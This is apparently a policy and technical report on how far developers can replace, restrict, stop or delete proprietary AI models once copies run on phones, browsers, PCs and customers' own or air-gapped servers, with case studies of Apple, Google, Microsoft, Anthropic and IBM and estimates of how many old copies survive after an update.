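# How far AI models can be withdrawn once they run on users' devices and customers' own servers

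## Between hosted models and open weights

AI developers usually keep their models on their own servers or a cloud company's and let people use them over a network. Some also place copies on machines that belong to users or customers. A phone can come with a model built into its operating system, and a bank can run one in its own data centre. These models remain proprietary because the developer has not published them or given anyone the right to copy them freely. But whoever holds the phone or runs the data centre may be able to disconnect the model from outside networks.

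A developer may later want to disable a copy of its model that runs on a user's device or a customer's server. The developer may have found a dangerous flaw, fallen out with the customer or received a government order. Its options depend on what it handed over, who runs the machine, and whether the machine can still receive messages from outside.

### What a copy consists of

Today's AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units with a very large number of connections between them. During training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of these connections whenever the model makes mistakes. These strengths are called weights (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Once training ends, the weights are a file of numbers, and that file is the trained model.

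The file containing a model's weights can be quite small. Apple's technical report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a model of about 3 billion parameters (essentially, weights) that runs on the company's devices, and a training method that lets each weight take up as little as two bits. If every weight took two bits, the file would be about 750 megabytes, small enough for a cheap memory stick. The most capable models are also files, but they are far larger and need racks of specialised chips to run.

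Inference means running a trained model. The machine loads the weights into memory, turns the user's request into numbers, passes those numbers through the network's layers and converts the output into text, an image or an action. None of this requires the developer, so anyone with the weights, software that supports the network's design and enough suitable hardware can run the model offline, even years later.

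Possession of the model file matters so much partly because a copy costs next to nothing to make and works as well as the original. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Possession of the weights also changes who controls the safeguards. A commercial AI product includes more than the weights. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. A developer running a model on its own servers can watch for abuse and tighten a filter quickly, but someone who has the bare weights can leave the filters out. Refusals trained into the weights remain, though a holder who can retrain the model can remove many of those too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that stolen weights would therefore pose much the same risks as published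 ones, and thieves would face none of the legal and commercial pressures that restrain a legitimate developer. The report says that no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights was known as of December 2025.

A copy is useful, though, only to someone who has a computer that can hold the model and, if the file is encrypted, the key. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, argues that the hardware and expertise needed to run and retrain the largest published models confine the risk of misuse mostly to well-resourced actors. This is some reassurance about members of the public but less about corporate or government data centres, since an organisation that takes delivery of a large model has usually arranged for the chips to run it.

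### The two ends of the range

A hosted model runs on servers that its developer or a cloud company controls, and users reach it over a network. Whoever controls those servers can switch the model off for everyone at once.

On 12 June 2026, the American developer Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government covering two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive told it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, including Americans, because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. Its other models remained available. The company disputed the grounds for the order and objected that the government was recalling a product deployed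 to hundreds of millions of people.

The withdrawal was politically contentious but technically easy, because Anthropic did not have to find or gain access to any customer's machine. Restoring the models was also easy. The Commerce Department dropped the controls at the end of the month in return for security commitments, and access began returning on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

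Open weights are at the other end of the range. The developer publishes the file for anyone to download and run, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. If the developer later wants to withdraw the model, sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take the file down, which will put off many casual users. But copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere will remain, so a determined person will still find one. The developer also cannot push a fix to all users, as the host of a closed model can. It can only publish a corrected version and hope that people adopt it.

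Tse and colleagues call open release one-directional because a company can open a proprietary model at any time but cannot close it again.

Discussions of AI policy tend to treat hosted models and open weights as the main choices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a finer scale than most, with seven levels of access that range from models no outsider can use, through apps and programming interfaces, to the free publication of weights, data and code. None of the seven covers weights that leave the developer's premises in protected form. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) aims to get past the framing of open versus closed, but it too is about published models. A proprietary model on someone else's machine fits neither category well. Its developer has handed over the file, as a publisher of open weights does, but to a limited set of recipients, on set terms, and often with some technical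 means of reaching the copy afterwards.

### Four arrangements in between

The most widespread kind is probably the model built into an operating system or a browser. The vendor ships it with that software, and it is stored on the device and runs on the device's own chip. Many users will never have made a decision about it. The vendor's control over the copy comes from supplying the surrounding software and its updates. One example is Apple's 3-billion-parameter model, which powers features across its devices and is available to app developers.

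An on-premises system run by a cloud company is rather close to hosting, because the company installs its own equipment in the customer's data centre and its own staff operate it. Customers have been able to run Anthropic's Claude models this way through AWS AI Factories since 2 December 2026. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) explains that the customer supplies space and power, while Amazon's cloud division deploys and operates the machines. OpenAI's models are becoming available by the same route, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026).

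The customer gains control over where its data goes here, but *Claude on-premises* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German trade analysis, notes that the vendors decide which models are offered in which country, that neither vendor describes operation without any network, and that nobody has suggested the customer owns the weights or could take them elsewhere. On that evidence, the customer has the model file on its premises but does not control it.

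When a customer runs a model itself under licence, the vendor gives it the weights and the software to run them. The customer's staff install both on the customer's servers, and a contract sets out what they may do with them and for how long. In 2025 the French developer Mistral offered its Mistral Medium 3 model for installation on customers' own servers without publishing the weights. Because the vendor does not operate the servers, it relies on the contract and any checks it has built into the software. The customer decides whether the server can contact the vendor at all.

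Models can also be installed on air-gapped systems, which have no network link to the outside, so the owner has to carry in or approve everything that enters them. Military and intelligence organisations are the obvious users. In 2025 Google announced that it would offer its Gemini models on Google Distributed Cloud, a version of its cloud for customers' own premises, and TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* reported that the offer would extend to air-gapped sites.

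An air gap is a feature of the network and does not depend on who signed which contract. A customer can put a licensed model behind one, and a cloud company can supply equipment for use behind one. It deserves separate treatment because the developer can get a correction to the model, or an instruction to stop, through only if somebody inside agrees to bring it in.

The table places the four arrangements between hosted models and open weights. Holding the weights means having physical possession of the file, but the holder may be unable to read it because it can be encrypted.

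| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who runs the machine | Network link to the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Developer or cloud company | Developer or cloud company | Always; users have no other way in |
| Built into an operating system or browser | User, in storage that the vendor's software manages | User | Usually, with gaps whenever the device is offline |
| On-premises, run by a cloud company | Cloud company, inside the customer's building | Cloud company | Yes, in the arrangement Amazon offers |
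| On-premises, run by the customer under licence | Customer | Customer | If the customer allows one |
| Air-gapped installation | Owner of the site, or a contractor working inside it | Owner of the site, or a contractor working inside it | None |
| Open weights | Anyone who has downloaded them | Anyone with suitable hardware | None needed |

Real products will not always fit one row. A laptop that its owner never connects to the internet is, in effect, air-gapped. If a customer runs a licensed model on servers rented from a cloud company, both the customer and the cloud company can reach the model file.

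### Who can stop a copy

Up to five parties may be able to stop a given copy of a model. The developer needs some channel to the machine if it doesn't host the copy itself. The operator, meaning whoever runs the machines the model is on, can shut it down directly. In an AWS AI Factory, the operator is Amazon's cloud division, which neither developed Claude nor uses it for the customer's work.

An administrator in the customer's organisation can usually remove a model from employees' computers or block access to a server. The administrator also runs the firewall, so they can block the developer's messages. Users have more limited forms of both powers over their own devices. They may be able to turn a feature off, and they can delay an update or stay offline.

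Governments can order a model stopped, but they usually need one of the other parties to carry out the order. The June directive took effect within hours because it went to a company that could shut the models off directly. If thousands of customers had been running the two models on their own servers, an order to Anthropic alone would have achieved only what Anthropic could do remotely, and officials would have had to pursue the customers as well. A government can also be the customer that a developer might want to cut off, as on the US military networks where Anthropic's models have run.

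When all these parties agree to stop a copy, the person nearest the machine can simply do it. Stopping it is difficult when the developer wants it stopped but the people who have it are unwilling, unreachable, or unaware that anything is wrong.

For customers, Cornelißen argues, having Claude on the premises largely settles whether the provider can see their data. It does not assure them that they could carry on if the provider no longer wanted to supply the model, or was no longer allowed to. In Cornelißen's view, an organisation that takes this risk seriously has to use open models. A product that makes customers less dependent on the developer also reduces the developer's power to withdraw the model.

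The practical ability to stop, replace, restrict or delete a copy of a model after delivery can be called withdrawal power. A developer has practically all of it with a hosted model and practically none with open weights. In between, the developer can lose the network link, custody of the weights, or both. When a licensed model runs on a customer's server that contacts the vendor every day, the customer has custody of the weights but the link still works. A phone in flight mode loses the link for a few hours. The question is how much withdrawal power remains after each kind of loss.

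## What it means to withdraw a model

A developer that withdraws a model may want to keep it from spreading, change how it behaves, stop it from running or have it erased. If the model is hosted, one company can do all four from the same place, so there is little reason to distinguish them. If a copy runs on a user's device or a customer's own server, each requires a different method, and a vendor may be able to do some but not others.

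### Deployment corrections

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, was an early attempt to set out the options for pulling back an advanced model that turns out to be dangerous after release. O'Brien, Ee and Williams urged developers to prepare these options. They argued that testing before release will miss some dangers, partly because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model already in use, for instance by connecting it to other software.

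They described five kinds of correction. A developer can block certain users or admit only approved ones, cap the number of prompts, remove features, forbid high-stakes uses, or shut the model down. Shutdown ranges from taking the model off the market to cutting the data centre's power or destroying the model.

Developers can combine partial measures. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, people use a company's model to destabilise a small country's government. The company brings back a limit on prompts per hour but exempts emergency services and other safety-critical customers. Such measures matter more as customers come to depend on a model. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its model Galactica after three days, before many people had built anything on them.

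All of this assumes that the developer, or some other company between it and the users, still controls access. O'Brien and colleagues limit their framework to models that people reach through an interface the developer controls, and they call the same restrictions largely unenforceable for open-source models. For copies held by partner companies, they mainly recommend that developers require those partners to carry out any correction the developer decides on. In an appendix, they add that cloud companies could also enforce a shutdown, since they own the machines on which most large deployments run.

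*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses twenty ways of governing models while they are in use. It distinguishes among the developer, the deployer who runs the model, the people who use it and anyone who retrains it. Fifteen of the twenty are built on technology already in commercial use, but Ansari finds that they can be relied on only if the deployer cooperates. The ratings draw on evidence from commercial providers, so they are less informative about models run on local machines.

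*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that governance mechanisms built into AI chips could work even in military and industrial systems that have no network connection, although chips already in circulation would stay outside any such scheme for a long time.

### Six acts of withdrawal

For a copy on someone else's machine, withdrawal divides into six acts.

| Act | What the vendor achieves | What may remain |
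|---|---|---|
| Refusing new copies | Nobody can obtain the model from the vendor any more | Every copy already delivered |
| Replacing | A different version takes the old one's place | The old version, on machines that do not take the update |
| Restricting | Some users, functions or uses are no longer possible | The other functions, and the complete weights |
| Stopping | The copy no longer runs | The file, which may run again later |
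| Deleting | The file is gone from that machine | Backups and copies elsewhere |
| Confirming | The vendor knows that one of the other acts took effect | Any copies the vendor never knew about |

Refusing new copies is usually the easiest step in withdrawing a model, because the vendor controls its own catalogue. Sometimes "withdrawn" means only that. On IBM's *Foundation model lifecycle* page for its cloud service, watsonx.ai, a withdrawn model is one that customers can no longer prompt on IBM's shared hardware. IBM has a page of the same name for the watsonx.ai software that customers install on their own machines. There, withdrawal means that customers cannot newly install the model from a given software release onwards, but those who already installed it can keep using it. Both pages list the largest Llama 3 model, so IBM has withdrawn it in both senses.

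IBM's installed software can also restrict a model before withdrawing it. Existing copies may still answer prompts, while the customer can no longer retrain the model or deploy new copies.

Google has different powers over Gemini Nano, the small model that runs inside its Chrome browser. According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), Chrome checks for a new version when it starts, downloads the whole model in the background and then swaps it in without a pause. Chrome also deletes the model if the disk is nearly full, if a company's administrator disables the feature, or if the user has not met other eligibility conditions for 30 days. It can do this in the middle of a prompt. None of these triggers is a decision by Google to recall a faulty model, though Google writes the browser's code and could presumably add such a trigger.

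Anthropic has much less power over the copies of Claude on US military networks. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in a dispute between the company and the government, records unrebutted evidence that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once it is deployed there. Anthropic also cannot patch the model the way software companies patch a program. It has to train a new model to replace the old one completely, and it cannot install the replacement itself. Cloud companies and the Department of War (the Defense Department) test the new model before approving it for operational use.

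Outsiders find it hard to confirm that a model has been withdrawn, even when its developer hosts it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine developers that offer models through public interfaces and found that none published enough for an outsider to verify that the model being served was the one described in its safety documents. When a copy runs on a user's device or a customer's server, the developer can't check directly either and has to rely on a report from the machine or the people who run it. A report that the file has been deleted does not rule out a backup.

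*AI Debris* (2026), a paper about what failed AI systems leave behind, proposes a decommissioning protocol that lists specific actions and the evidence required for them. If a customer agreed to supply that evidence, the developer would have more than the customer's word to rely on.

### The right, the means and the knowledge

A vendor may have the legal right to withdraw a copy of a model but no technical means of doing so, such as an update channel or a licence check. The right comes from a contract, a licence or a law, and laws may define withdrawal and recall in their own terms. The vendor also needs to know which copies exist and whether anyone still uses them.

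Claude's military deployment shows that a developer can have a contractual right to limit how a model is used without the technical means to enforce it. Anthropic's usage policy prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California called the policy "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic could not enforce technologically, and found that the company could not directly see how the Department used the model. A monitoring tool recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. If the Department had broken the policy, Anthropic might have had a good legal claim without ever learning of the breach.

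The developer of a hosted model can switch it off at once, but may have promised customers a minimum level of service. O'Brien and colleagues warn that developers face legal risks if their contracts do not cover the right to withdraw a model, and suggest that contracts include exceptions for extraordinary cases. Otherwise a developer could come under pressure to restore a dangerous model.

They also advise developers to keep records of who can reach a model and how, who else has full access to it, and where it runs. Such records are harder to keep up to date once copies run on hardware the developer doesn't control. If a copy stops contacting its developer, the owner may have deleted it, or may have disconnected it from the network and kept using it. The developer can't tell which from the lost contact alone. IBM's installed software shows a warning when someone prompts a withdrawn model,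 which helps customers who hadn't noticed the withdrawal. But the warning goes to whoever sent the prompt, so IBM can't learn from the warning alone that the copy is in use.

### Ending support, removal by users and built-in limits

When a vendor ends support for a model, the customer's copy keeps working. IBM stops updating a withdrawn model in its installed software, but explains how customers can set it up again as a custom model after the software drops it. Ending support does no harm if the model was withdrawn because a better one had come out, but it makes matters worse if the reason was a dangerous flaw, because the copy keeps running and nobody will fix it.

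Ending support can still remove a capability when the vendor also replaces the model. Apple used to let app developers train adapters, small add-on files that specialise its on-device model for a particular task. In *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, one developer notes that each adapter works with only one version of the model. An Apple employee replies that Apple no longer supports adapters as of OS 27, the 2026 generation of its operating systems. An app that depends on an adapter can therefore no longer use it once the user updates, even though Apple has not changed the adapter file.

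Users can also remove a model themselves. Google told 9to5Google (2026) that in February it had begun giving Chrome users a setting that turns off Gemini Nano and removes it, after which the browser no longer downloads or updates it. This deletes the model only where users choose the setting, so Google could not rely on it to remove a faulty version from every computer.

Built-in limits, meaning the refusals and tendencies trained into the weights, may prevent some of the same harms as a later restriction would. But the developer cannot tighten them in response to something it learns after delivery unless it can replace the copy.

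### Four hard cases

An iPhone that is never updated keeps the same on-device model, even if it is online every day. Apple's *Foundation Models updates* explains that the model changes when a person moves to iOS 26.4, and again with iOS 27. Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* therefore gives app developers sample code with one set of instructions for the newer model and another for devices still on versions 26.0 to 26.3.

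Apple can therefore replace the model on phones whose owners update, but on this one it has to wait for the owner to update. A vendor may be able to withdraw nearly all copies of a model but not the rest, so its ability to withdraw the model has to be judged copy by copy. An app developer may have more immediate control over its own feature. Apple suggests that apps can fetch their prompts from a server, which would let the developer change the app's instructions to the model without changing the model itself.

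A licence may also end while the file stays on the customer's disk. The customer then loses permission to use the model, but the copy keeps working unless software or hardware checks the licence, so expiry alone does not withdraw the model in practice. If there is such a check, the copy stops working, but the file remains and would run again if the licence were renewed.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for chips that enforce rules on their own use, argues that requiring an unexpired licence is the only reliable remote off-switch, because an owner who controls what reaches the device can block any message telling it to stop. A model copy that needs such a licence would still have some residual time, the period it keeps working after someone decides to withdraw it.

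An update that replaces a model with one that behaves differently can reasonably be called a withdrawal of the old version. The old model is gone from that machine, even though the product keeps its name and the user may notice nothing. Apple advises developers to record how their prompts perform on the old model before they update, because Apple includes the old model only during the beta period. In Chrome, a website's code cannot check which version of Gemini Nano it is using, though a person can look it up on an internal page of the browser.

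Hosted models change under fixed names too. Abraham and Bucknall found that DeepSeek had served several versions of a model under the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024. If a developer swaps models to remove a flaw, a successful swap shows only that the old weights are no longer in use. Someone still has to test the new weights for the same flaw and for new ones.

In the last case, the operator running the machines can stop a copy but the developer cannot. Anthropic could not shut down Claude on the military networks, but on 5 March 2026 the Department of War's chief information officer instructed the department's units to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days. On Amazon Bedrock, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, Amazon runs outside developers' models in accounts that those developers cannot enter. A developer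 that wants to stop a copy there needs Amazon to act.

A cloud company will often agree to stop a faulty model because it has a business relationship to protect. The Department removed Claude for its own reasons, and Anthropic could not have forced it to do so. Ansari rates none of the twenty mechanisms as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

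## Models built into phones, PCs and browsers

Apple, Google and Microsoft each put language models on their customers' devices. Each also supplies the operating system or browser that downloads the model, controls which apps can use it and installs new versions. As long as a device keeps accepting the vendor's software, the vendor can do much of what it could do if it hosted the model itself, though it may take months instead of minutes.

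### From delivery to deletion

Before delivering a model, the vendor's software checks that the device has a fast enough chip and enough memory and storage. The weights then arrive as a download or as part of the operating system, which keeps them in a folder it manages. Apps normally send prompts to the vendor's software, which runs the model and returns the answers, rather than opening the weights file themselves.

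When the vendor replaces a model, the device can keep running the old version until the new one has downloaded. To disable a model, the vendor changes the software around it, for example by removing a feature, denying an app access to the model or tightening a filter, but the weights stay on the disk. A user or an administrator can have the weights deleted, or the software can delete them under a rule the vendor wrote beforehand.

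Of these steps, only delivery and replacement always need some kind of connection, because the device has to receive new weights. A vendor could write a rule that disables or deletes a model on a device that has been offline for a year, but it would have to write the rule before the device went offline and couldn't base it on a flaw discovered later.

### Apple's model and its adapters

Apple can change both its on-device model and the filters around it through system updates. It most recently changed the model in versions 26.4 and 27, and it describes the 26.4 model as better at following instructions and using other software tools. The same round of changes included new filters, called guardrails, which Apple adjusted to block harmless content less often.

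Apple tells app developers to retest their prompts whenever the model changes and rewrite them where necessary. If a prompt is written into the app's code, changing it requires a new release of the app. If the app fetches its prompts from a server, the developer can change them without a release and go back to an earlier prompt when a new one causes trouble. Apple suggests that apps check for new prompts when they start and store them on the device, so that the latest ones also work offline.

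This gives developers a limited way to correct their apps. If an app's travel assistant began giving false train times, its developer could instruct the model to stop answering questions about trains, without waiting for Apple to ship a better model. The phone would still have to connect once to receive the new instruction.

Until OS 27, developers could also train adapters, add-on files that specialise the model for one task. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, each adapter is about 160 megabytes, and developers should keep adapters on a server so that each device downloads only the one that fits its model. Developers could train and test adapters freely but needed Apple's permission to ship them in an app.

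An adapter works with only one version of the model because it modifies the particular weights it was trained alongside. According to Apple's documentation, quoted by Crosley, an app that tries to use it with another version gets an error. Developers who wanted to support several system versions had to train an adapter for each version of Apple's toolkit. When Apple replaces its model on a phone, it therefore also disables every adapter made for the old model, without having to find out which apps use them.

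Apple announced the end of adapters at its 2026 developer conference, according to an employee's reply in *Adapter Problem*, another thread on its developer forum. The employee suggests using the models already on people's devices or supplying a custom model through Apple's Core ML or Core AI software. Phones that stay on OS 26 can presumably keep using their adapters. If a developer switches to a custom model, changes to Apple's model no longer affect the app's weights, but the developer has to withdraw the custom model if it turns out to be faulty.

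OS 27 also complicated Apple's own task. All devices on a given system version used to run the same model, but in *Foundation Model Variation within the same iOS different hardware*, an Apple employee explains that there are now two. The more powerful one, AFM 3 Core Advanced, runs on devices such as the iPhone 17 Pro and on Macs with an M3 chip or later and at least 12 gigabytes of memory. Other devices run AFM 3 Core. At least four Apple models may be in use at once, counting the one in versions 26.0 to 26.3 and the one introduced in 26.4. If someone finds a dangerous flaw in one, Apple has to test the others too.

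### Gemini Nano in Chrome

Google can change the model in its Chrome browser without updating the user's operating system. Chrome normally downloads Gemini Nano the first time a website or extension tries to use one of the browser's built-in AI functions. It runs a short graphics test to estimate the device's speed and, according to Google, uses the result to choose between a version with about 4 billion parameters and one with about 2 billion. Some devices without a suitable graphics chip can run the model on their main processor, but Chrome doesn't download it to devices that are too weak.

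On its help page, Google now asks for about 20 gigabytes of free space for the download, although the models themselves still take up about 4 (Kerns, 2026, *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants*). It also asks for a connection without a data cap (InternetUA, 2026, *Chrome став самовільно скачувати на диск ШІ-модель розміром 20 ГБ*). If the connection drops, Chrome picks up the download where it stopped. Closing the browser pauses the download, which resumes if the user opens Chrome again within 30 days.

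Google replaces the whole model with each update because the weights can differ so much between versions that sending only the changes would save little and could be slow. Chrome looks for a new version when it starts, so someone who leaves the browser open for three weeks may run an old model for that long, even with a perfect connection. Updates have to meet the same conditions as the first download, so a laptop that now connects only through a phone with a data cap might keep its old version. The one exception is that Chrome skips the check for free disk space if a model is already there.

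Some Chrome functions, such as proofreading, also use small add-on weights, similar to Apple's adapters. Chrome checks for new add-ons every day and can apply them to the model already on the disk. If the fault were in the proofreading add-on, Google could replace it without changing the main model. Fixing a fault in the main model would require a full download of a new model and new add-ons to match.

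Chrome deletes the model because of low disk space, an administrator's policy or 30 days of ineligibility. The 30-day rule is the closest Chrome has to an expiry date. Eligibility may depend on using the AI functions, so an unused copy may be deleted without any message from Google. But the rule doesn't remove a copy in regular use on a suitable device, which is the copy Google would most need to reach if the model were dangerous.

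After Chrome deletes Gemini Nano, it does not download the model again by itself, but a website can start a new download by calling one of the browser's AI functions. To withdraw the model completely, Google would have to stop offering the file as well as delete the existing copies.

In May 2026 many users noticed the model for the first time, as a file of about 4 gigabytes called weights.bin. PhoneArena's *Chrome is silently reserving 4GB on your device for no apparent reason* objected that Chrome had downloaded the file without telling users or asking their permission, and said this raised legal questions, especially in the European Union. It also reported that Chrome downloaded the file again if users deleted it. Google replied that Chrome removes the model from devices without enough resources, and pointed to the setting for removing it, which Google had been introducing since February.

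Many users still didn't have that setting, called "On-device AI", in May, according to Android Authority's *How to remove Gemini Nano from Chrome* (2026). Without it, they had to disable two experimental options on a hidden page, restart the browser and delete the folder by hand, and a later Chrome update might undo all of it. By August, Kerns was telling readers just to turn off the AI features in Chrome's settings.

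Google's statement that Chrome doesn't download a deleted model again by itself covers only deletions that Chrome carries out. When a user erased the file but left the AI functions on, Chrome could still download it again the next time something called for the model. The new setting matters because Chrome will respect the decision that the user records there.

The critics have a good case on consent. Four gigabytes is a lot of storage on a small laptop, and many owners never asked for the features. But if Google can download a model without asking, it can also replace a faulty one on the computers of people who never read a warning. A fair compromise would be to ask before the first download and update the model automatically afterwards. People who declined would have no copy for Google to withdraw later.

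### Android and Windows

On Android phones, a system service called AICore downloads Gemini Nano, runs it for apps and, according to Google's *Gemini Nano*, keeps it up to date. The model can change without the user installing a new version of Android. Features such as summaries and suggested replies work offline.

Google's *About Android AICore* says that when AICore downloads a new model, the phone may keep the old one for up to three days so that it can switch back at once if the update causes an error. This is sensible for ordinary updates, since the phone avoids downloading gigabytes again. But if Google is replacing the old model because it is dangerous, a fault in the new one could bring the dangerous model back, unless Google told AICore not to return to it.

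Microsoft's equivalent is Phi Silica, a small language model for Copilot+ PCs, which are Windows machines with a special chip for AI. Microsoft's *Windows Copilot+ AI components* describes the model as part of Windows, though Microsoft updates it separately from the system's main features. New versions arrive through Windows Update, such as *KB5124880* for PCs with Intel chips, which Windows downloads and installs automatically in place of the previous release. This update requires the latest cumulative update to Windows, so a user who puts off general updates will also miss the new model.

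Microsoft is unusually open about when it changes the model. It publishes the date and version number of every release, and users can check their update history to see which version they have, so an administrator can find out which PCs are behind. It is harder to tell whether a release fixed a particular flaw, because the summary of the Intel update describes it only as a new release.

App developers need Microsoft's approval to use Phi Silica. It is one of Microsoft's Limited Access Features, which an app can use only with special authorisation or a token. Developers without approval have to request the token on a form, and the features aren't available in China. In the sample code in Microsoft's chat app tutorial, *教程:使用 Phi Silica 和 WinUI 3 创建聊天应用*, the developer pastes the token into the program as text.

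The token lets Microsoft decide who may build on the model, and Microsoft could refuse a developer whose plans looked harmful. The token may be less useful for withdrawing access later, because an installed app carries its token with it, and Microsoft would probably have to change Windows or the app to invalidate that token. Withholding tokens also leaves the model on the PC, where Windows features and other approved apps can still use it.

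Users can also block individual apps from using local AI models, through a Windows settings page that shows which apps have used them recently, according to Notebookcheck's *Windows 11 ships nine AI components, you can delete one* (2026). In August the only AI component that users could remove from the released version of Windows was the image generator, which Microsoft had turned into a separate package on the day it became removable. Users could not remove Phi Silica, although Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 is finally getting an uninstall button for AI models* reports that a test version had shown an Uninstall button for it. Microsoft had not said whether a removed component might return with a later update.

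### Apple's news summaries

Apple has already had to withdraw one use of its on-device model. In late 2024 iPhones began grouping notifications and summarising them in a sentence. One summary of BBC notifications said that Luigi Mangione, the suspect in the killing of an American health insurance executive, had shot himself, which the BBC had not reported. Willison (2024) recorded that the feature also summarised a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, as saying that he had been arrested.

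After the BBC complained, Apple at first promised only to make clearer which text was a summary. In January 2025, a test version of iOS 18.3 switched off summaries for news and entertainment apps, put the remaining ones in italics and made them easier to turn off for other apps, according to *Apple Pausing AI Notification Summaries for News* (Brome, 2025). Apple told Silicon Republic (2025) that the news summaries would be "temporarily unavailable" while it worked on improvements.

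Apple removed notification summaries for news apps but left the model in place. *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025) notes that summaries were still available for other types of apps. Willison understood that Apple's on-device model produced them. If that is right, the same weights were still used to summarize people's messages after Apple removed the news summaries.

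Apple's response was reasonable, because the errors did the most damage when they appeared under a news organisation's name, and removing the whole model would have disabled features that nobody had complained about. But Apple did not fix the model's tendency to make such errors, so a wrong summary of a message from a relative could still upset someone.

The change was also slow compared with one to a hosted service. About a month passed between the false headline and the test version. Because the change came in a system update, an iPhone on the earlier release would have kept summarising the news until its owner installed the new one. Users who disliked the summaries could turn them off immediately in the settings, without waiting for Apple.

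### What survives offline

All of these models keep working offline. Microsoft says that Phi Silica's responses stay consistent regardless of network conditions, and Google advertises offline use as one of AICore's advantages. An app that sends difficult requests to a larger model on the vendor's servers will lose only that part of its service without a connection.

| Product | How a new version arrives | What can keep the old one in use |
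|---|---|---|
| Apple's on-device model | With a system update | The owner doesn't install the update |
| Gemini Nano in Chrome | As a download that Chrome looks for when it starts | The browser stays open, or the computer is offline or on a capped connection |
| Gemini Nano in Android | As a background download through AICore | The phone is offline; after an update, the old version can also stay in reserve for up to three days |
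| Phi Silica | Through Windows Update | The PC is offline or has missed the latest cumulative Windows update |

In every row, the model stays on any device that isn't updated. The owner needs no technical skill and doesn't have to copy the weights elsewhere, which is a separate and harder task. A tablet left in a school cupboard keeps the old version, as does a laptop whose owner has deliberately blocked updates.

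People who block updates miss security fixes and new features, and some apps will eventually stop supporting their system. Most users therefore have a reason to update sooner or later, but someone who specifically wants the old model can keep it on a spare device that they use for nothing else and never connect to the internet.

### How many of ten million copies would remain

Suppose Apple wants to withdraw a model from ten million iPhones. All of them can run the next major version of iOS, and only that version replaces the model. Figures on how quickly people updated to iOS 26 and iOS 27 give a rough idea of how many copies would remain.

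iOS 27 came out in the week of 14 September 2026, as Christoffel (2026), in *iOS 27 adds three new iPhone features you’ll use all the time*, reported. TelemetryDeck, a company that collects usage data for app developers, tracks how many devices run each version. In TelemetryDeck's *iOS Versions Market Share in 2026* (2026), iOS 27 had just over 16 per cent at the end of September and 36 per cent at the end of October. A straight line between the two gives about 25 per cent after 30 days, which would leave 7.5 million copies of the old model.

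By 3 December, about 80 days after release, iOS 27 had reached 60.7 per cent in the same company's data (Vaculík, 2026, *iOS 27 přebírá vedení. Na většině iPhonů už vystřídal předchozí generaci*). On day 90, 3.9 million copies would remain if nobody else updated in the next ten days, or about 3.2 million if people kept updating at November's pace.

iOS 26 is a better guide to the one-year figure because it came out on 15 September 2025. MacRumors' *Apple Reveals How Many iPhones Were Running iOS 26 Before WWDC* (2026) gives Apple's own count for 7 June 2026, 265 days after release: 79 per cent of all iPhones had iOS 26 and 21 per cent had something older. Vaculík's figures put about 9 per cent of devices on systems older than iOS 26 in early November 2026, some 410 days after release. The share on older systems after exactly a year was probably between 9 and 21 per cent.

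| Time since release | Share of devices that have updated | Old copies left, out of ten million |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | About 25% | About 7.5 million |
| 90 days | 61% to 68% | 3.2 to 3.9 million |
| 365 days | 79% to 91% | 0.9 to 2.1 million |

These are estimates for a hypothetical withdrawal, and they mix two systems and two ways of counting. The one-year range overstates how many copies would remain, because it includes some older phones that can't install iOS 26. Among iPhones from the last four years, 86 per cent had iOS 26 by day 265, which would leave 1.4 million copies instead of 2.1 million.

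The early figures may be wrong in the other direction. TelemetryDeck (2026) warns that its data come mostly from American and European apps by small developers, whose users tend to be more technically minded. These users probably update sooner than average. 9to5Mac's *Are people updating to iOS 26?* (2026) reports Apple's first count for iOS 26, in which only 66 per cent of all iPhones were on the new system after 150 days. At that rate, 3.4 million copies would remain after five months, about as many as the table gives for three.

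Apple could replace old copies considerably faster by putting the new model in a smaller update. TelemetryDeck's *iOS Minor Versions Market Share in 2026* (2026) shows that iOS 26.6 first appeared among the most used versions in the last week of July and had passed 60 per cent by the beginning of September. At that rate, fewer than four million old copies would remain after about six weeks, compared with more than six million if the model came with iOS 27. The version before iOS 26.6, 26.5, reached nearly 80 per cent in the summer.

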